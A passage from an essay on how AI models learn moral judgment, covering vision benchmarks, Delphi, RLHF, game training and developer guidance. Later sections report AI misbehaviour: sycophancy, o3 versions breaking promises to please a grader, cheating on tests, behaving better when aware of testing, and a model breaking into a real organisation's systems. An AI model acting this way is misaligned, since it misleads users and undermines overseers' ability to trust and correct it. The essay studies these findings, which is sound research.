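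On MM-MoralBench, many models became more accurate after the user disagreed. Most were still right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, because each of the two possible answers was correct for half the images. The images originally came with text, which Rabby and colleagues left out. They selected images that seemed clear without it, but some may not show what made the act wrong. With scores this low, it is therefore hard to tell whether a model was agreeing with the user or was confused by the image.

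Prompting a model to base its reasoning on what is visible greatly reduced the changes, in one case from 27% to under 1%. This is encouraging, but a model that never changed its answers would score even better on this measure.

### Can a caption replace the picture?

One experiment suggests that a short description can convey much of what a picture adds. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) paired ordinary actions with photographs of settings that could make them wrong. Reading a book, for instance, is fine on a sofa but not while driving. Five people judged whether each action was wrong, okay or impossible in the scene.

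On the 934 cases where the judges were unanimous, GPT-4 scored 43.2 when given only the action, not far above the 33.3 expected from guessing. It scored 74.7 when also given another model's description of the photograph. The vision-language models of the time, which were given the photographs, scored between 34 and 42. Those models are long obsolete, but GPT-4's improvement still shows that a written description of an image can greatly improve a model's score.

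However, the way Han and colleagues built the test favours captions. They started with written contexts, such as "driving a car", and searched for photographs with matching descriptions. This tends to select photographs whose important features a caption would mention. The nurse's patient would be hard to find this way, because a typical caption would say only that an elderly woman is lying in a hospital bed.

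### Through the wearer's eyes

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 first-person videos of everyday activities. A model has to choose both the most appropriate action and the best justification for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person filming has to help without getting stuck as well. The best action is to get to dry ground first.

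People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, but it dates from 2025 and is now well behind the leading models. The table shows how often three older models got both right with different kinds of input.

| Model | Questions only | With a written description | With the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
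| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |

Always picking the same option would score 25.3%. All three models scored lower than that when given only the questions, because Rezaei and colleagues had removed questions that models could answer from the text alone.

Here the description helps much less than the video. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the descriptions and may have left out the decisive details, so the gap doesn't prove a fundamental limitation of language, although Rezaei and colleagues say it does. The reasoning model o3-mini also scored 41.5% with the same descriptions, up from 15.0% without them and slightly above GPT-4o's score with the video. The descriptions evidently contained more than the other models could use. To show a limit of language, researchers would need to give people the best descriptions that other people can write, and find that the readers still score well below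 92.4%.

The human score is also a little too high. Two people checked every answer, and the researchers rejected 58% of the items they first sampled, which would have removed many of the questions that divide people. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined the questions and found that people often disagreed with the official answers. For a video of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the official answer was about clearing up later, not the immediate danger from the mower.

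Li and colleagues therefore dropped the multiple-choice format and had twelve newer models propose actions themselves and say which visible facts and reasons supported each one. Human annotators had done the same for 190 clips, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The score combines three marks between 0 and 1, for the actions, the facts, and how well the two are connected. It is the cube root of the product of the marks, so a sensible action with the wrong support earns less than it would if the marks were averaged. A model with marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.43, although its average mark is 0.63.

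When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the annotators' full instructions, its answers scored 0.55 against the human annotations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scored 0.47. The twelve models often proposed plausible actions and picked out relevant facts, but they were worse at finding all the reasonable actions and connecting each one to the facts that supported it. This is a serious weakness under Haas and colleagues' definition of competence, because an agent that does the right thing for unrelated reasons performs well without being competent.

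A score of 0.55 is hard to interpret, though, because people also disagree with each other. When two annotators worked on the same clips, their agreement was 0.91 for the reasons but only 0.61 for the action they chose. People seem to notice much the same considerations in a scene but weigh them differently.

### Missing data or poor use of it?

A model that mishandles a picture may have missed a detail, or seen it and failed to use it. Rezaei and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 100 answers and attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. In Yang and colleagues' dilemmas, models made better use of the numbers in a picture after copying them out. Both results suggest that much of the problem is how models use what they see.

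*EgoGapBench (2026)* describes one way this can go wrong. Its pilot study added an answer option to some EgoNormia questions. GPT-4o got 57.5% right when the added option described something from a different video, but only 42.4% when the option described something happening in the video shown. A Gemini model dropped from 62.6% to 32.4% and chose the added option about half the time. The models apparently tended to choose what was happening, even though the question was what the person filming should do.

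A model may use images poorly because caption writers leave so much out of its training data. It may be able to detect a strained smile and still not have learned that the smile casts doubt on "I'm fine". This error would look like bad moral reasoning, though better captions might have prevented it. More pictures alone may not be enough, since in *The Grounding Gap* the models trained on images were no more humanlike in what they associated with abstract words.

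Researchers could separate these explanations by filming actors who refuse pain relief in the same words, some playing patients in pain and others playing patients who mean no. One group of nurses would judge from the films which patients meant it, and another would judge from descriptions written by experienced colleagues. If the readers did as well as the viewers, words could convey what nurses need to make that judgment, at least when a skilled observer chooses them. If a model then did well with the descriptions but badly with the films, it would have enough information about polite refusals but fail to recognise them on film.

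### What a camera can't record

A good recording of the ward would preserve much that the patient's chart leaves out, including her posture, how far away her pudding was and the glance at the corridor. With sound, it would also preserve her tone of voice and the pause before she answered. EgoNormia's tests gave the models one frame per second, without sound or continuous motion.

A camera worn by a nurse points wherever he turns his head. He films a patient's shoulders because he was already looking at them, while a colleague who missed them would come back with footage of the drip alarm. So even video can reflect what the person wearing the camera noticed. A fixed camera above the ward would avoid this, but few patients would want one there.

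Pictures are also bad at conveying some things that words convey easily. A photograph of a man leading a crying child out of a shop might show a father or a kidnapper, and the words "her father" would settle it. Similarly, hours of footage could show that the patient hasn't moved since four o'clock, but not that she refused pain relief after her last operation and regretted it. A viewer would have to be told that or have been there. Pictures also leave out touch. A nurse who straightens the patient's pillow may feel her tense up, which no ordinary camera records but he could easily write down.

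Norms that a small group has worked out for itself are harder to see in images. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated communities with arbitrary hidden rules, where they could watch other characters receive a red X for breaking them. The best model completed its task without breaking the rule only 55.3% of the time. Misreading the images is an unlikely explanation, because the models also received a written description of where everyone was and who had been marked.

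The nurse is also answerable to his patient. She is speaking to him, he has to reply, and he will see her again tomorrow. If he misjudges her, she can snap at him or tell his manager. Someone watching the recording can see all of this but doesn't have to answer her.

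## Can correction and practice teach what reading cannot?

People learn much of what they know about right and wrong by living with others who object when they get it wrong. A nurse who misreads a patient may be scolded by the patient or her daughter, while a student who makes the same mistake in an essay only loses marks. Pretraining gives a model nothing like the nurse's experience, but developers also correct models afterwards, and some researchers let them practise in simulated worlds.

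### "Look, he's crying"

Drawing on studies of families at home, the psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated that parents press children between two and ten to change their behaviour every six to nine minutes, or about 15,000 times a year. In *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000), he argues that some kinds of correction teach much more than others. A parent can threaten, withdraw affection, or point out the harm: "Look, you pushed him and he's crying." Hoffman calls pointing out the harm induction. It draws the child's attention to the victim while he is still in front of her, so that she feels for him and realises that she caused his distress. Hoffman thinks that after enough of these episodes, she will feel guilty without a parent pointing out the harm.

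Most of the evidence fits this theory. In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class children of about 12 showed more guilt and consideration if their mothers used induction, and less if their mothers relied on force and threats. Julie Krevans and John Gibbs (1996) found that parents who used more induction had more helpful children, and that the children's empathy accounted for the connection. These are only correlations, though. Parents may reason more with children who already listen, and kind parents may have kind children partly because they share genes. Experiments avoid this problem but test more minor behavior. Leon Kuczynski (1983) told nine- and ten-year-olds not to look at some attractive toys while they did a dull job. When nobody was watching, children resisted better if the adult had explained how looking would affect someone else.

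Plenty of picture books contain the parent's sentence, but they are about somebody else's push, and no real child is crying. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (1979) had a small group of mothers record how they responded when their toddlers hurt someone. Toddlers whose mothers explained with feeling tried more often to comfort the victim and make amends, whereas calm explanations made little difference. This is some support for the claim that the right words alone don't give people moral competence.

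Children also learn a lot without adults correcting them. Judith Smetana (1984) watched toddlers in day care and found that when one hit another or took a toy, the victim often reacted, but usually only the adults minded when a child broke a rule about orderly behavior. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) had three-year-olds watch an adult deliberately do something once with unfamiliar objects. When a puppet then did it differently, many of the children objected. They had inferred a norm from a single example, even though no norm really existed.

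Rewards can make children less helpful. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) gave some 20-month-olds a toy each time they helped an adult, and these children later helped less than children who had received praise or nothing. Models may not react the same way, but this result is a reason to be cautious about comparing the rewards in a model's training to a good upbringing.

### What nurses learn on the ward

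Patricia Benner's *From Novice to Expert* (1984) applied the Dreyfus brothers' five stages of skill to nursing. Her team interviewed 21 pairs of new and experienced nurses, questioning each nurse separately about the same episodes of care. They also interviewed or observed dozens more nurses and students. The beginners mostly described tasks and rules, while the experts described the patient. One psychiatric nurse said she couldn't always justify telling a doctor that a patient was psychotic, but that she was never wrong. Benner thought nurses typically become competent after two or three years in the same kind of job.

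Benner's experts were nurses with a reputation for expertise, so the study describes how respected nurses talk but doesn't measure how often they are right. The psychiatric nurse's certainty is no evidence that her diagnoses were correct. Experience alone is also not enough to make a nurse an expert. For *Expertise in Nursing Practice* (1996), by Benner, Christine Tanner and Catherine Chesla, Jane Rubin studied nurses who had worked for years but whom nobody considered experts. They had trouble even recalling particular patients.

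Daniel Kahneman, who was sceptical of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it, agreed in 2009 that it should be trusted only when the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A patient who hides her pain out of politeness still provides cues, but no feedback on whether they were read correctly. Practice without feedback can even make people worse. Kenneth Prkachin and colleagues (2004) found that people who had just seen many faces in strong pain, as a nurse on a surgical ward does every day, became less willing to judge that the next person was in pain.

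### What a rater's choice can pass on

Developers correct chatbots in a more roundabout way. RLHF has three steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number, so that the numbers fit the raters' choices.
3. The chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which could otherwise lose the ability to write coherently.

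The second step usually relies on this formula, where rA and rB are the reward model's numbers for answers A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose someone types, "Day after my hip op. Can't sleep and don't want to trouble anyone. Any good films?" Answer A suggests three films and asks whether pain is keeping her awake. Answer B suggests the same films without asking. Out of 100 raters, 75 prefer A. The two answers' numbers fit these choices best when A's is about 1.1 higher than B's, because 1/(1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75. The best difference would be zero if the raters had split evenly, and about 2.2 if 90 had preferred A.

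The raters don't have to give a reason. Some may not know what made A seem kinder, but their choice still raises its score. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model can learn what the winning answers have in common, even if nobody has named it. For example, most people in the trolley studies couldn't explain why harm as a means seemed worse to them than harm as a side effect. If the same people rated a chatbot's answers, the reward model could still learn the distinction from their choices.

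This makes RLHF an exception to the idea that people can teach a machine only what they can say. But, as *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) emphasises, the values a model learns this way stay implicit, so nobody can read them and check whether they are good. The formula also loses information. A difference of 1.1 could mean that three quarters of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that everybody leans slightly towards A but wavers.

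A rater can't use a comparison to pass on anything about a scene he didn't see. Suppose two patients type the message about films word for word, one lying rigid with pain and the other just bored. The rater sees the same words both times, so neither his choice nor the reward model's score can depend on which patient wrote them. A rater who has worked in a hospital may know that people who write such things are often in pain, and can pass on that expectation, but he can't teach the model to tell these two patients apart.

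The obvious remedy is to show more of the scene to both the model and whoever corrects it. In 2014, Marian Bartlett and colleagues filmed people with an arm in painfully cold water, and the same people pretending to be in pain. Viewers couldn't tell real pain from fake better than chance, and even after training with feedback they were right only 55% of the time. A computer system that learned from labelled videos was right 85% of the time. This result is encouraging because the system learned to use cues that most people neither notice nor write about, though faking pain isn't the same as hiding it. The system could learn these cues because its labels came from the experimenters, who knew which pain was real, rather than from people guessing by eye.

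### A textbook of 1.7 million verdicts

The best-known attempt to train a model directly on people's moral judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe how they took a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated, white American crowdworkers. Delphi then classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

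On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need explicit moral teaching. But Delphi had been trained on questions of exactly this kind, while GPT-4 was given no examples. An earlier model, GPT-3, improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the judgments, fewer than 2,000. It probably had most of what it needed already, and those first judgments mainly taught it what kind of answer people wanted.

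Delphi was also fairly good at recombining what it had learned. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new situations that added a detail to a simpler case, such as mowing the lawn late at night if you live in the middle of nowhere. Whenever the detail made people's judgments more or less favourable, Delphi's judgments shifted in the same direction, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases.

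Delphi's mistakes were often strange. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but judged $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the website soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Delphi also rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. When Jiang and colleagues gave it about 8,000 statements that some group has a particular human right, it rejected 1.3% of them, most often for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the rejection rate to 0.2%, so some of the rejections may have accurately described how the world treats poor people.

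Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to the whole project of training machines to make ethical judgments from text. They argue that averaging moral judgments is unlike averaging a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox, which comes close because the ox has a weight. They point out that in parts of Europe a majority is prejudiced against Roma people. In their view, societies work out their ethics through debate, and a machine that gives the average verdict shuts that debate down, with no one answerable for the verdict. Jiang and colleagues reply that they meant Delphi to predict judgments, not to issue them. I think Talat and colleagues have the stronger argument, because "It's wrong" sounds like a judgment to whoever asked.

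Talat and colleagues also object that the crowdworkers judged short snippets of text, with hardly any context, as stand-ins for real situations. The workers' verdicts could therefore teach Delphi how people react to a description, but no number of them would help it notice anything that descriptions leave out.

Even within text, it isn't clear how far such training generalises. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from 2018 to sort situations by the moral concern behind them. Its accuracy on new cases barely improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, although the same model kept getting better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In larger models, the training examples that seemed to help most with a new case were those that resembled it on the surface. Liu and colleagues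 think this is a basic obstacle, because very different acts can raise the same concern. Two of their examples of subverting authority are hiding marijuana use from one's mother and kicking a child out of his own birthday party. Many people would call the second cruel instead, so the model's accuracy may have been limited partly by labels that nobody could reliably predict.

### Practice in invented worlds

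In all of this training, someone gives the model a case and grades its answer. In reinforcement learning, a model can also act in a simulated world and learn from the consequences. How much morality it learns depends on what that world rewards, and most game worlds reward the wrong things.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) showed this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* with 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, which Snoswell and colleagues singled out as a rare test in which nobody picks out what matters. A team spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' code and marking everything a player could do that was morally good or bad. When an expert plays, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely but not for helping an old man.

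Hendrycks and colleagues gave an agent what they called an artificial conscience, a language model that flags immoral actions so that the agent values them less. The agent then did considerably less harm and still made about as much progress in the games. But the language model had learned its morality from written judgments rather than from playing the games.

The alternative is to build morality into the rewards. Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The prompts called the moves "action1" and "action2" so the model couldn't rely on what it had read about the game.

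| Model | Opponent | Model's points | Opponent's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

One version of the model was rewarded for its own points and learned to defect. A "deontological" version lost three points whenever it defected against a player who had just cooperated, and it almost entirely stopped doing so. A "utilitarian" version was rewarded for both players' combined points and learned to cooperate. Moral rewards also partly reversed the selfish strategy in models that had already learned it.

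Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The deontological version followed its norm almost perfectly. The utilitarian version kept cooperating in every game, including one where defecting sometimes gives the players a higher total payoff.

Like the early answers of Wittgenstein's pupil, the model's choices in training fit more than one rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating raises the total by two points whatever the opponent does, so "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" earned the same rewards throughout training. Nothing in those rewards favoured learning the first rule over the second, and more practice at the same game wouldn't have helped. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have ignored the opponent's last move, but this doesn't explain why it should have learned a more sophisticated rule.

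Always cooperating isn't safe. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites evidence that moral constraints can make models easier for selfish opponents to exploit. Somebody also has to write the reward. This is easy for a matrix of points, but for a hospital ward it would require the kind of moral code that McDowell thought impossible. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, propose combining fixed moral rewards with reward models that learn from people. This seems sensible, though it means relying on raters again.

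A newer paper, *Pedagogical Games*, found more surprising transfer after training a model only on numerical games, without any moral language. In unrelated interactive environments, the model then took 35% fewer harmful actions in the best case, though this result was not typical. This worked only with public goods games, in which everyone decides how much to pay into a shared pot, and only when the games were neither too simple nor too hard for the model. Training on games between two players who respond in kind to each other's moves had no comparable effect. The numerical games contained no information about which actions are harmful in other environments, so the model must already have known that, presumably from text, and the games must have made it more inclined to act on that knowledge.

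If so, practice may be better at getting agents to act on what they already know than at supplying missing knowledge. That would be useful, since the agents that broke rules to meet a performance target often recognised afterwards that they had done wrong. But these games are very different from a ward. They have no faces to read, and the only consequences that count are those the designer thought of.

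### Whose disapproval counts?

A child learns her family's manners from her family rather than from a panel of strangers. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) would explain why this matters. In this theory, a sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, even a raised eyebrow. A behaviour is a norm if a community has an established habit of encouraging it through sanctions. The habit persists because of precedent, and the behaviour it favours may be arbitrary.

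Some norms are explicit, meaning people can state them as rules. Others are implicit, meaning people agree about particular cases but have no standard way of putting the norm into words. One example is how close to stand to someone you are talking to. Among friends and family, what is appropriate depends on people's history with each other, such as who paid for dinner last time.

On this theory, text can still teach implicit norms if it contains enough approval and disapproval, and people's writing is full of both. But in RLHF, the wrong people do the sanctioning. If a norm consists in how one hospital's patients and staff react, a rater in another country can only guess at it. Leibo and colleagues discuss decentralised post-training as a possible remedy. A hospital might then correct its own assistant, and the night staff might correct it differently from the day staff. These corrections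 could teach the assistant what Collins would call collective knowledge, and even some of what a small group has settled among themselves. A central developer is unlikely to collect either.

Correction could equally teach bad habits. Leibo and colleagues accept that sanctions can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. Their theory explains how people come to share a norm, but leaves open whether the norm is a good one. If colleagues sigh at a nurse who spends too long with one patient, he will learn to take a patient's "Don't trouble yourself" at face value.

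Current models don't seem very good at learning from seeing others sanctioned. In NormGym, even the best model often failed, although it could watch others get a red X for breaking the hidden rule. Conversation may work better. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put one agent trained to cooperate among untrained agents in a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, and found that it could spread cooperation just by talking to them. Presumably a persuasive agent that cheats could spread cheating in the same way.

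### Learning to please

A model trained by correction learns whatever the corrector rewards, and people often reward answers that flatter them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed comparisons used for RLHF and found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), people talked to a chatbot about a personal conflict. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better. A model trained on those ratings would learn to give answers that have these effects.

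Tacit judgment can get lost when a model is corrected, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, partly using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but they couldn't point to a measurement that showed this. OpenAI released the update because the measurements it did have looked good.

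The patient in bed 4 would probably give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that accepted her "Don't trouble yourself" and wished her good night, because she wouldn't want to be a nuisance to the chatbot either.

A model may also learn to pursue a high score for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. This is normally hard to test, because a model that aims to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that aims for a high score as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. So they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish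 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
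| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a late version that predicts honesty will be rewarded keeps its promise about nine times in ten, and anyone testing it would conclude that it is honest. In Haas and colleagues' terms, it performs well without being competent, since the promise isn't its reason for acting honestly. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though more in some tests than in others. After a different model was trained in a way that encouraged cheating on tests, its tendency to follow the grader more than doubled.

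OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and most graders in this kind of training are programs that check an answer, not people. The documents also caused part of the drop among early versions, probably by making both copies think more about honesty. But the comparison between early and late versions doesn't depend on this, and it suggests that more correction can make a model worse in one respect while its scores improve. This fits Hoffman's view that children who obey from fear of punishment learn to watch the parent instead of the victim.

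### Reasons where the rules run out

Developers have started to acknowledge that they can't write a rule for every case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published Model Spec as its formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover, and said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

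Anthropic had moved in the same direction in January 2026 with a new constitution for Claude. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but otherwise Anthropic prefers explaining its reasons to laying down rules. It argues that a model may generalise from a narrow rule to a view of itself. If a model learns always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest, it may conclude that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The nurse who asks every patient twice because the checklist requires it could draw a similar conclusion about himself.

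The constitution also says that Anthropic cares more about Claude's practical skill in handling real situations than about its moral theorising, which fits Aristotle's view of ethics. But the method is still largely textual, because Claude uses the document to write training examples and to rank answers. This training gives Claude the kind of explanation a parent gives in Hoffman's induction, but without the crying child in front of it.

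There is some evidence that explaining principles works for written cases. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model with the single principle of doing what is best for humanity made it less likely to show several kinds of harmful behaviour, although specific principles gave finer control. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained a small model on reasoning as well as verdicts for written dilemmas, and it applied the approach it had learned, utilitarian or deontological, to new dilemmas. However, Claude Sonnet 4, another model, had written the reasoning, and following a named theory is the part of ethics that is easiest to write down as rules. The new dilemmas also came from the same collection as the old ones and had the same format, a choice between two actions.

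Evidence about conduct is more mixed. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained o3 to reason about written principles against deceiving people, and its rate of covert misbehaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made o3 more likely to realise it was being tested, and Højmark and colleagues note that the improvement carried over to new situations less well when the model was more aware of being graded. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched months after publishing the constitution, still broke into a real organisation's systems, although it should have worked out that they were real.

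No published experiment seems to show that teaching a model the reasons behind rules improves its situated judgment. To test this, developers could train copies of a model on the same cases, some with the rules alone and others with the reasons as well, and have them all write handover notes from the transcript of a whole evening on the ward. They could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to convince half the copies that the grader only wants short notes. If a copy still mentioned the woman in bed 4, it would be doing so for her sake, or at least not to please the grader.
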